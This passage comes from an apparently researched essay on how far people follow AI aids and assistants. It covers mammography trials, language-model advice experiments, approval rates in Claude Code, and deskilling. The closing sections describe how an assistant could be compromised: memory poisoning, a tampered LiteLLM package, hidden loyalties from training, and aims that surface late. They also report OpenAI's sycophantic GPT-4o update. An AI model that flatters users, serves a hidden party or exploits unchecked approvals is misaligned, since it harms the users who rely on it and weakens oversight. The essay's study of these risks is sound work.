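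*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises earlier results from the trial, in which radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, while their reading workload fell by 44 per cent. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This suggests that the AI helped radiologists find dangerous cancers early, not just growths that would never have caused harm.

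Screening with AI could find more cancers overall and still cause new misses, if the software gave some cancers a low score and the single radiologist then looked less carefully. Such cancers would tend to show up later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. Gommers and colleagues found 12 per cent fewer interval cancers with AI. The difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no sign that the AI caused more misses than it prevented. Screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it. In both groups, 98.5 per cent of women without cancer got the all-clear, so the extra detections did not come with more false alarms.

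The trial is much stronger evidence about the overall value of AI in screening than the experiments with planted errors, because it used real software and real patients, and researchers followed the patients to see who developed cancer. But it measured the whole arrangement at once, so it doesn't show much about how often radiologists overruled the software when it was wrong. Much of the benefit may have come from the sorting, which gave the most suspicious scans more attention. Other designs let the AI add to what radiologists find without influencing their first reading. In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and scans that the AI scored above a set level went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had picked them out.

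AI does not always improve results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well on its own. A later trial found a modest improvement. Physicians in the first study may have been too reluctant to use good advice, and encouraging doctors to trust AI less could increase that reluctance.

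### Better averages, harder errors

The Swedish results and the planted errors are compatible. Suppose that a doctor is right with probability *a* when the aid is right, *b* when the aid is wrong, and *u* with no aid at all. If the aid is right a share *p* of the time, the doctor's overall accuracy is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. The aid improves on working alone when

*p* > (*u* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

Dratsch and colleagues measured how often radiologists graded mammograms correctly when an aid was right and when it was wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that every radiologist would grade 70 per cent correctly alone. The very experienced ones would then benefit from any aid that was right more than about 67 per cent of the time. The inexperienced ones followed wrong suggestions more often, so they would need an aid that was right more than about 84 per cent of the time. If the inexperienced ones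 would get only 60 per cent right alone, their threshold would drop to about 67 per cent. An aid that was right 95 per cent of the time would help all of them on average, although the inexperienced ones would get four out of five mammograms wrong when the aid was wrong.

The formula treats *b* as fixed, but it probably isn't. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that clinicians may become more complacent as an AI's errors become rarer. Suppose one aid makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases and doctors catch 60 of them, while a better aid makes 10 and doctors catch 2. Patients are much safer with the better aid, because doctors miss 8 mistakes instead of 40. But doctors miss 80 per cent of the better aid's mistakes, compared with 40 per cent of the other's. The better aid's mistakes may also be harder to spot, because an aid that handles easy cases well will make most of its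 remaining errors on difficult ones.

For ordinary errors, a hospital that refused the better aid because its doctors would become less alert would usually harm more patients than it protected. But this depends on the aid continuing to make only ten mistakes, and on someone noticing if it starts to make more. The Swedish researchers could count interval cancers and compare the number with that in a group screened without AI. Graham has no comparison group for his electricity bills. If his assistant's error rate rose from ten in 1,000 to 100 in 1,000, he might approve nearly all of the additional mistakes before he realised anything had changed.

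## How readily do people follow language models?

Unlike software that marks polyps, a language model can answer questions on many subjects and explain its answers at whatever length the user wants. Researchers have studied how people respond to such advice for only a few years, but most of the evidence suggests that people follow it readily, even when it is wrong.

### What is new about the advice

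Ibrahim and colleagues describe features of language models that encourage overreliance. Models write fluently and state made-up facts as confidently as true ones. They often add citations and neat structure, which readers associate with expertise. Readers also tend to take a statement as confident if it lacks a hedge such as "probably" or "I'm not sure". Many models are also sycophantic, tending to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, and people rarely look for mistakes in an answer that confirms what they already believe.

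When the GPS receiver on the Royal Majesty lost its satellite signal, it displayed a few small letters. Language models usually give no equivalent warning. Ibrahim and colleagues report that models could not reliably express uncertainty, so users can't count on an answer to sound less certain when it is a guess.

A model will also give reasons when asked. If Graham asks why the new tariff is cheaper, the explanation he gets may look as good for a false saving as for a real one. But it does give him something to check. If it mentions a lower standing charge, he can look for the standing charge on his last bill.

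Someone who has had twenty good answers about tax from a model may also expect its next answer, about medicines, to be just as good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* described the abilities of leading systems as "jagged". As of February 2026, they could answer expert-level science questions but had trouble counting objects in an image or recovering from basic errors in a long task. Few human experts are this uneven, so experience of judging people is a poor guide to where a model will fail.

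### Personal advice from GPT-4o

In the UK AI Security Institute's trial, 75.6 per cent of participants who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o later said they had followed its advice. So did 59.5 per cent of a control group who talked to it about their hobbies. Much of the higher figure may therefore reflect a general willingness to try what a chatbot suggests, or to report having tried it.

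Luettgau and colleagues told participants that the advice came from a language model and that they should treat it with caution. Two to three weeks after the conversation, they asked participants what they had done. They also had a model rate how consequential each piece of advice was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take to carry out. More than 60 per cent of participants followed advice with high or very high stakes, and the rate did not clearly fall as the stakes rose. Of the participants with the most severe problems, 62 per cent followed the advice.

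Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users do not rely less on a model when the stakes are higher. This would be a serious failure of calibration, but people may have thought hard about important advice and still taken it. The advice was also mostly harmless. A filter replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them, and even without it fewer than 1 per cent of participants would have received a potentially harmful reply. The trial therefore measured how willing people are to follow mostly acceptable advice, not overreliance.

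Following the advice didn't seem to help people much, either. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a personal problem reported slightly lower well-being than those who had discussed hobbies, but by the follow-up there was no difference. Participants who acted on the advice reported feeling better than those who did not, but the same was true in the hobby group. So people who were ready to make a change may have been more likely both to act and to improve.

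These results rely on what participants said they did. Someone who already planned to update their CV could honestly count doing so as following advice, and others may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Comparing the two groups removes any bias that affects both equally, so the 16-point gap is more trustworthy than the 75.6 per cent figure.

### Wrong answers to puzzles

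*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,372 participants, on whether people follow bad advice from a language model. Participants solved puzzles from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with AI access could open a chat with GPT-4o whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

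In the first experiment, participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed the model 93 per cent of the time if it was right and about 80 per cent of the time if it was wrong. People without AI solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People with AI solved 71.0 per cent when the model was set to be right and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. They also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without AI. Among people with AI, those given more puzzles on which the model was set to be wrong were not clearly less confident than the others.

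Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But the 80 per cent figure overstates the AI's influence, because the model's wrong answer was the one that many people reach by themselves. Participants without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Someone who would have answered 10 cents anyway still counted as following the model when it gave the same answer. The 14-point fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. Researchers can also ask people for their own answer first and count how often they switch to the AI's, which Ibrahim and colleagues call the switch fraction.

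The experiments also can't show how closely people scrutinized the answers. Shaw and Nave counted every wrong answer that a participant took from the model as surrender, even if the participant had thought it through and found it convincing, which would not be deference. The experiments don't identify which features of the model led to surrender. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on people who treat AI as human, points out that the experiments did not test whether human-like cues cause it.

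The third experiment tested whether rewards and feedback would make people more careful. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned at once whether they were right. They rejected the model's wrong answers 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the others. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious.

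| Puzzles solved | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| With AI set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| With AI set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback raised accuracy in every row, including the one without AI. But people who received them still did about 19 points worse with a wrong AI than without one, compared with about 12 points worse for those who didn't. The comparison is rough because each participant solved only one puzzle without AI, but there is no sign that trying harder removed the harm. The experiment also can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback, which is usually harder to provide outside the laboratory.

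The same data give a reason not to be too hard on the participants. By the formula for when a fallible aid beats working alone, the first experiment's figures imply that access to the AI helps if it is right more than about 36 per cent of the time:

(45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) ≈ 0.36.

Any leading model now easily passes that threshold on puzzles like these. Someone who usually followed it without thinking would get more of them right than someone who always worked alone, and would spend less time on them.

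### When people stop saying "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied a case in which the AI was almost always wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would make up an answer.

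In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36 per cent of the time without AI and 6 per cent of the time when they could consult it. Across the groups with no money at stake, correct answers fell from 27.5 per cent without AI to 9.2 per cent with it. Some people must therefore have given up a correct answer, or one they could have reached, for the model's wrong one, and not just answered questions they would otherwise have declined. Confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100 with AI in the one experiment that measured it.

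Paying people for accuracy helped a little. In later experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. They asked the model for advice less often when they had the choice. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, much as AI summaries now appear above search results. The payments raised the share of correct answers from 7 to 14 per cent, but people without AI got 27 per cent right. A larger penalty might have had more effect. The results fit the judgement in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that automation bias depends partly on accountability.

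Someone who doesn't know the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon can reasonably accept a guess from an AI that is usually right. Participants had little way of knowing that the researchers had chosen the questions to make it fail. The participants' confidence is harder to defend. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually correct.

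### What overreliance looks like on screen

People mostly use assistants for work that doesn't have a single right answer. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 participants three tasks closer to ordinary use: ranking items by how useful they would be for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a scientific article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to include plausible errors and defend them if anyone objected. It changed facts in the article and gave false admission prices for tourist attractions. It could also claim that matches are crucial on the moon because oxygen is limited there.

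A browser extension recorded every click, scroll, copy and paste, and software grouped similar stretches of activity. Liu and colleagues then compared these groups with how many planted errors people left in their work or, for the ranking task, how much the model worsened their answers. When planning the trip, people who relied heavily on the model often pasted five or six long passages a minute without editing them. People who relied on it less pasted one to three and often changed the text. A period of careful reading at the start of a task never appeared in the groups with high overreliance. In the ranking task, some heavy users went back to the model before placing each item, while lighter users read its answer once and then ranked the items themselves.

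Some of the heavy users had doubts. Nine people paused for a long time before typing and rewording a follow-up question, such as "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant wrote, "I discussed with it the reasons for my disagreement, and it convinced me." These people were paying attention, but they took their doubts back to the model that had made the error instead of looking elsewhere. A search for "moon oxygen matches" would have helped them, but a warning to think critically might not have helped much.

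The link between copying and overreliance is less informative than it looks, because Liu and colleagues measured overreliance in the trip task by counting planted errors in the final itinerary. Anyone who pasted more of the model's text would tend to end up with more errors. Careful reading at the start is a more interesting sign because it comes before the person has adopted anything, though it may still reflect conscientiousness or interest in the subject. Participants had only 15 minutes for each task, and the researchers told them to use the model and warned that they might earn less if they didn't take part seriously. Several patterns also came from very few people, so an employer who used them to identify careless staff would wrongly accuse many people who just type fast.

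### Incidents outside the laboratory

Ibrahim and colleagues looked for overreliance in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. They had three language models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, classify 1,339 incidents by title and description. They counted only the incidents that all three models classified as overreliance, which came to 147, or about 11 per cent. These incidents involve every kind of AI system, so the figure doesn't measure how many people chatbots have misled.

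To check the labels, one of the researchers classified 100 incidents without seeing the models' votes. The published error rates imply that the models had flagged 37 of these, and that the researcher agreed about 26 and found 11 more among the rest. If the whole database followed the same pattern, the models would have flagged about 44 incidents wrongly and missed about 200, so the true total could be twice the models' count. This correction is itself uncertain, because the paper describes the sample as half flagged and half unflagged, which doesn't match the 37, and because a second human coder might have disagreed with the first.

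The larger problem, which a better classifier would not fix, is that an incident gets into the database only if somebody notices the harm and reports it. Graham's extra £9 a month does not make the news the way a fake court citation does. The database also doesn't record how often people used AI safely, so we can't use it to calculate a rate of harm. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that the known cases of harm are often isolated and attribute this partly to a lack of good ways to measure overreliance. They may be right, but the lack of measurements is not evidence that overreliance is a large problem.

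### Old models and short sessions

Most of these studies used models that are now out of date. Luettgau and colleagues used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, Shaw and Nave also used GPT-4o, and Liu and colleagues used GPT-4. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on the newer GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These three models were often right, but all failed to identify the vehicle that the character Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*.

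As with the medical aids, better models make it less risky to follow advice without checking, but they do not obviously make people better at rejecting the remaining errors. In two of the studies, the researchers told the model to make mistakes, so its ability had little to do with how often it was wrong. A current model with the same instructions would probably defend its mistakes more convincingly than GPT-4 did. A model that reliably indicated when it was unsure could make its mistakes easier to catch, but none of these experiments tested one.

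The sessions were also short. Participants in the puzzle and film experiments answered six or seven questions, and even Liu's sessions took only about an hour and a half. Luettgau and colleagues followed up weeks later, but they were measuring what people did after a single conversation. There is good evidence that people will follow wrong advice from a language model they have just started using, and it agrees with what happened to the physicians who used ChatGPT. But six or seven questions are too few for people to form much of a habit.

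Participants may have followed the advice out of habit, since many had probably used chatbots before. They may equally have reasonably expected chatbots to be right most of the time, or just wanted to get through a low-paid online survey. Luettgau and colleagues found that more experienced chatbot users were slightly more likely to follow the advice. This could be because using chatbots builds a habit of following them, or because people who find the advice useful use chatbots more.

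As with Graham, we can tell a habit from a reasonable expectation by seeing what people do when the answers start to go wrong. Shaw and Nave's results were mixed. Participants who received payment and feedback rejected wrong answers twice as often as the others, but they still followed more than half of them, even though the feedback pointed out each of the model's mistakes.

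## Does following an assistant become a habit that outlasts its grounds?

The people who kept following a chatbot after feedback exposed its mistakes had used it for a few minutes, whereas Graham has used his assistant for a year. Whether he would keep tapping "approve" after it became unreliable depends on how that year has changed him, and people use "habit" for at least three different changes.

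He may have learned an estimate of how reliable the assistant is. He skips the check because he expects to find nothing, and if he starts to see mistakes he should lower the estimate and check again. A long good record can make this slow even for someone who reasons sensibly. Suppose Graham judges the chance that the next answer is right by a standard rule of thumb:

(right answers so far + 1) / (all answers so far + 2).

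The assistant then starts getting half its answers wrong, and he notices every mistake. If it had given 20 right answers before the change, his estimate drops below 90 per cent after four more answers. If it had given 500, the drop takes 124. The rule assumes that the assistant never changes, which is a poor assumption for software that updates overnight. Someone who allowed for sudden changes would give recent answers more weight and react much sooner.

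Graham may instead have acquired a routine that a cue sets off, like a driver who has moved house and still turns towards the old one. Psychologists test for this by teaching a rat to press a lever for food, then making the food unappealing, for example by pairing it with illness. If the rat presses less when it next sees the lever, it was pressing to get the food. If it presses as much as before, psychologists call the pressing a habit. The equivalent for Graham would be to tell him that someone has hacked the assistant, wait until he is cooking, and see whether he still taps "approve".

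Or he may have become deskilled. He knows that the assistant is unreliable and wants to check its advice, but he hasn't read an electricity bill in a year and can no longer tell a good tariff from a bad one.

| What the year left behind | After he notices several mistakes | After a warning that the assistant is compromised | After he loses the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| An estimate of reliability | Checks more | Checks at once | Copes as well as before |
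| A routine set off by a cue | Often approves anyway, especially when busy | Often approves anyway, especially when busy | Copes as well as before |
| Lost skill | Checks more but misses errors | Checks but misses errors | Copes worse than before |

These changes can occur together.

### After people see a mistake

The best-known evidence on estimates suggests that people abandon machines too quickly. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to forecast outcomes such as how well MBA students would do, then to choose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it do better than the human forecaster.

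If users of AI assistants behave like this, they will soon stop using an assistant that starts making visible mistakes. But the participants in these experiments were new to the model, and they made one deliberate choice with money at stake, after seeing how its forecasts turned out. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, cite the experiments as evidence that a bad first impression can make people too reluctant to use AI. Graham's first impression was good, and he makes each choice with a tap, mostly without learning how it turned out.

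### Advice that seems good enough

Landes, Francis and Everett tested more directly whether an AI's record affects how far people follow it. They used everyday dilemmas, such as that of someone who has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds it would fetch $300 online. In their first study, 189 people in the UK read advice on six such dilemmas. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but some participants thought it came from ChatGPT and others from a philosopher called Frederick Shields. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but Landes and colleagues found no difference in how far the two advisers swayed them.

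The second study gave some people a good reason to distrust their adviser. The 490 participants answered a dilemma and then tried "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to be either useful or useless. When one participant asked the useless version what to do about teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the useless version's quality at −33 and the useful version's at 38.

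Everyone then saw the dilemma again, with competent advice that supposedly came from AdviceAI. Their answers moved by an average of 18.5 points on a 100-point scale. People who had used the bad version said they were less willing to follow AdviceAI's advice, but the advice changed their answers about as much as other people's.

The third study tested whether people were responding to the assistant's reasons rather than its record. All 663 participants used the good version of AdviceAI, which then recommended the selfish option. One group got sensible reasons for it. Another got no reasons, only the recommendation and a restatement of the dilemma. The remaining group got absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200. The recommendation without reasons moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option, and sensible reasons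 moved them no further. Absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points away from it.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people look over each piece of advice for obvious faults and defer if they find none, a rule the paper calls "seems good enough". This fits poorly with the theory that trust builds with each success until the user stops checking. If participants had relied on an estimate of AdviceAI's reliability, the interpretive dance advice should have lowered that estimate, and later advice should have swayed them less. On this evidence, people will defer to an assistant without first seeing a year of good advice from it.

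That is only partly reassuring. If a bad record doesn't deter people, Graham may still follow his assistant after several bad answers, as long as the next one reads well. A misaligned or compromised assistant could easily avoid obvious absurdities like the sentient laptops. The result also weakens the case for blaming assistants for *training* people to defer, since many people seem ready to defer from the start.

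The findings may not carry over to questions about bills and medicines, though. Nobody can look up the right answer to the laptop dilemma, and silly advice about teammates is weak evidence that an assistant will be wrong about what someone owes an uncle. People also had only three exchanges in which to learn that the useless version gave bad advice. After they saw its competent advice, their rating of its quality rose from −33 to about 1, so they may have decided it had improved.

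The third study also may not have measured deference. Participants could see for themselves that $300 is more than $200, so a recommendation without reasons may have prompted them to think of the obvious reason and weigh it. No group answered the dilemma twice without advice, so some of the shift may have come from rereading the dilemma.

### The approve button

Routines are easiest to find in tasks where people press the same button hundreds of times. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, writes and runs code on the user's computer. Early in 2026, it asked permission before each action by default, but users could switch on automatic approval. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people with about 750 sessions.

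Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, so they may not simply have grown careless. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic suggests that people change how they supervise. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

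This is plausible, but interruptions are a loose measure of supervision. About a third of them supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent came when people had enough help to carry on alone. People who found the agent unhelpful would have given up long before their 750th session, so the experienced users may have differed from the others from the start. Still, the figures are a reason not to treat every skipped approval as a lapse of attention, because a programmer who watches the screen without approving each action may catch more than one who clicks "yes" every time.

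Later figures suggest that many people were routinely clicking "yes". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of requests to run a command or take a similar step. That could be sensible, since most commands are safe. But users were capable of saying no, since they rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presented for approval.

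To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session to about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

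Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing the requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in making human approval look bad. The testers also worked in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk. Neither point easily explains the fall from 17 to 5 per cent. A better alternative explanation is that the testers who reached 50 requests were people who clicked quickly from the start.

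We would expect this decline if the approval request triggered a routine, which would also fit the much greater resistance to plans, since plans appear less often and look different. But the testers may instead have been estimating the agent's reliability, since 50 harmless requests in a row are some evidence that the next will be harmless too. Tiredness and boredom would have the same effect. The testers did not know that the agent had become dangerous. The case for a habit in the psychologists' sense would be much stronger if half of them had received a warning and had still approved the command after 50 requests.

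### What users say to the assistant

Few people tell an assistant outright that they are handing over their judgement. In their study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation for "authority projection", meaning that the user treats the AI as an authority whose guidance is superior or definitive. The scale has four levels:

| Level | How the user treats the AI |
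|---|---|
| None | As a tool or a peer, with which they freely disagree |
| Mild | As an authority on some subjects ("you're the expert on this") |
| Moderate | As a better judge than themselves, regularly ("you know better than me") |
| Severe | As a supreme or divine authority ("I submit to your wisdom completely") |

Anthropic estimates that mild cases occur in about one conversation in 175, moderate cases in about one in 8,500, and severe cases in about one in 3,900, which would be fewer than 400 severe cases in the whole sample. Complete submission would normally be rarer than moderate deference, so the severe category probably captures something other than a stronger form of everyday deference. Some users in that category called Claude "Master" and asked permission for routine decisions, and a few of those conversations involved role play. The software also flagged some conversations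 in which the user gave the orders.

Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations that could plausibly distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, signs of actual distortion became more common as authority projection increased. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and regretted it at once. The phrase "It wasn't me" appears in one summary of their reactions.

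The link may be partly an artefact of the method. The software could detect regret only if the user came back and expressed it in the same conversation. People who tell Claude that it knows best may tell it more about everything, including their regrets. The software would miss both the deference and the regret of someone who voiced neither.

The same problem limits what we can learn about habit from the low rates. The study gives good evidence that people rarely declare their submission to an assistant, but very little about how many have stopped checking its work. Graham would score "none" every day of the year because he taps "approve" without ever telling his assistant that it knows better than he does.

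One trend could reflect a growing habit. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain this, because the rate also rose within those topics. The sharp increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the rise continued over several months, and a change caused only by new models should have been more sudden.

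Users may have grown more comfortable asking Claude for personal advice, which would resemble a spreading habit. But different people may have started using Claude, or users may have changed which conversations they rated. Better models could even have produced the trend. If models made fewer basic mistakes, users would have sent in fewer complaints, and the troubling conversations, which users tend to rate favourably at the time, would have made up more of the sample. The researchers did not follow individual users across conversations, so they could not separate these explanations.

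### When the assistant is gone

Another way to look for lasting effects is to take the AI away. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had participants judge from images of made-up tissue samples whether each patient had a made-up disease. The rule was easy. For half the participants, more dark cells than light ones meant the patient was ill, and for the other half it meant the opposite. A simulated AI gave correct suggestions for most samples but was always wrong about those with 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light.

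In the second experiment, people with the AI misclassified 35 per cent of these samples, compared with 6 per cent for people working alone. Everyone then classified more samples without the AI. Those who had used it still got 18 per cent of the 40/60 samples wrong, compared with 5 per cent for the others. In the third experiment, the error rate fell only from 37 to 33 per cent when the AI was switched off, although about four in five participants said they had noticed that it made mistakes.

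Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People who have been following labels may need time to go back to looking carefully, or they may have learned the AI's mistake as if it were part of the rule. The results for a new kind of sample, with equal numbers of dark and light cells, support the second explanation. Participants who had used the AI tended to put these samples in the category it had wrongly given to the 40/60 samples, although it had never advised them on evenly split ones.

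Bad advice can outlast the adviser in this way, but that isn't habitual deference, because once the AI was gone there was nothing to defer to. If Graham's assistant spent months describing expensive tariffs as savings, he could replace it and still have the wrong idea of what a cheap tariff looks like. It seems possible to weaken the effect, however. In their 2026 follow-up, Vicente and Matute found that people took on less of the bias when they were given a general warning about AI errors before they started.

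A mistaken rule is different from a lost skill, and hour-long experiments provide little evidence about skills built up over years. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 354 people solved fraction problems, some with an AI that would give them the answer. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had been using it did worse on these than people who had always worked alone, and they were less persistent. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so anyone who skipped a problem had chosen not to try.

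The participants are unlikely to have lost the skill, since people don't forget how to add fractions in one sitting. They may have been out of practice at making an effort, or just irritated that their helper was gone. Irritation would probably have worn off by the next day. If the reluctance to try lasts, though, it could matter as much as lost skill, because checking an assistant's answers also takes effort, which users can skip.

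There is better evidence that people who lean on an AI fail to learn a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half of them had access to an assistant based on GPT-4o, which would write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. Anthropic reports average scores of 50 per cent for the group with access to the assistant and 67 per cent for the other group. The group with access also wasn't significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

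The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and diagnosing errors in code), which is the skill a developer needs to catch an AI's mistakes. Scores also seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users into six patterns. In three of them, people kept thinking about the problem, for example by asking for explanations or only about concepts, and average scores ranged from 65 to 86 per cent. In the other three, averages ranged from 24 to 39 per cent. But the developers chose their own way of working, and those who were keener to learn may have both asked more questions and remembered more of the answers.

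These developers had never known Trio, so they had no skill with it to lose. The result applies less to Graham, who read his own bills for decades, than to a 20-year-old who has never read one without an assistant. For people like Graham, the most relevant evidence is the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies, which covered many months and disagreed about whether doctors who are used to AI do worse without it.

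### The missing experiment

Of the three kinds of habit, the estimate of reliability has the firmest support, at least for tasks with right answers. People rely less on a machine after they see it fail, sometimes much less than they should. Reliance may therefore not outlast its grounds for long when mistakes are visible, but if they are hidden, an out-of-date estimate can keep people following a bad assistant even without a deeper habit. The evidence on skills is good for failing to learn and mixed for forgetting. The most worrying possibility, a routine that continues after the user knows better, has the weakest evidence. The testers who approved dangerous commands make it a reasonable guess, but nobody had told them that the agent was unsafe.

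An experiment could settle much of this in about three months. Researchers would give people an assistant for household paperwork and refund any money its mistakes cost them. Participants could open each bill with one tap, and the software would record whether they did so before approving the assistant's summary. Half the participants would use the assistant for all three months. The other half would start two days before the end, so that they knew how it worked but had no time to form a habit.

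The assistant would then begin to make mistakes. Within each half, one group would get no warning. Another would get a clear message that the assistant had become unreliable and that they should check everything. A third would lose the assistant and have to find the errors in a stack of summaries.

If long-term users who got the message still approved more unopened bills than new users who got it, that would be strong evidence of a routine, because both groups would know that the assistant was bad. If long-term users opened the bills but overlooked more of the errors, and also did worse without the assistant, they would have lost some skill. If the two groups differed only when they got no warning, the most likely explanation would be that long-term users needed more time to revise their estimate of the assistant's reliability. The researchers could also redesign the approval screen for some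 people halfway through the final phase, for example with a new colour scheme. This should weaken a routine by removing its cue, but it would give nobody a reason to revise their estimate.

With about 140 people in each of the six groups, the experiment would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference if 20 per cent of one group and 35 per cent of another approved bills unopened. The total would be 840 people, fewer than Anthropic's testers. It would be harder to keep them for three months and then watch them for several weeks after the change to see how long any difference lasted.

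## What could a misaligned or compromised system do with users who no longer check?

Experimenters can choose when an assistant starts to make mistakes, but in ordinary use the mistakes can start without warning while the screen looks the same. Graham's assistant has the same name, friendly tone and "approve" button in January as it had in December. How much his habit of approving without checking could harm him depends on what can change in the underlying system and how long the change can go unnoticed.

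### How an assistant changes under its users

The most ordinary way for an assistant to go wrong is a flawed update. Developers regularly replace their models, and a new version can behave worse in ways their tests don't measure. An assistant can also change without retraining. Most run on a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally don't see, and editing one line of it can affect every answer.

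Attackers can also tamper with what an assistant reads or remembers. OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software security risks, lists "memory poisoning" as a threat to AI agents, in which someone plants false information in an agent's memory and so alters its later decisions. In one OWASP scenario, an attacker repeats a false pricing rule until a travel agent program treats chartered flights as free. The software around the model is another target. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports that a tampered version of LiteLLM, which dozens of agent frameworks use to connect to language models, was online for three hours in March 2026 and was downloaded nearly 47,000 times. Very few of the people who depend on such components will have heard of them, though the downloads don't show that anyone's assistant misbehaved.

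A model with a hidden loyalty serves somebody other than its user, because someone interfered with its training. It could give good answers for years, until a user asked about something that affected that party's interests.

An assistant's aim may become apparent only later, even if nobody has tampered with the assistant. One that aims for Graham's approval behaves exactly like one that aims to save him money, until a worse tariff is easier to persuade him to accept. It then recommends the worse tariff.

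Flawed updates, altered instructions and tampered components have all been publicly documented. Hidden loyalties and aims that surface late are harder to document, because a system that concealed them successfully would appear to serve users well until it acted on them.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

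The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, and it trusted the users' reaction over the testers'. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

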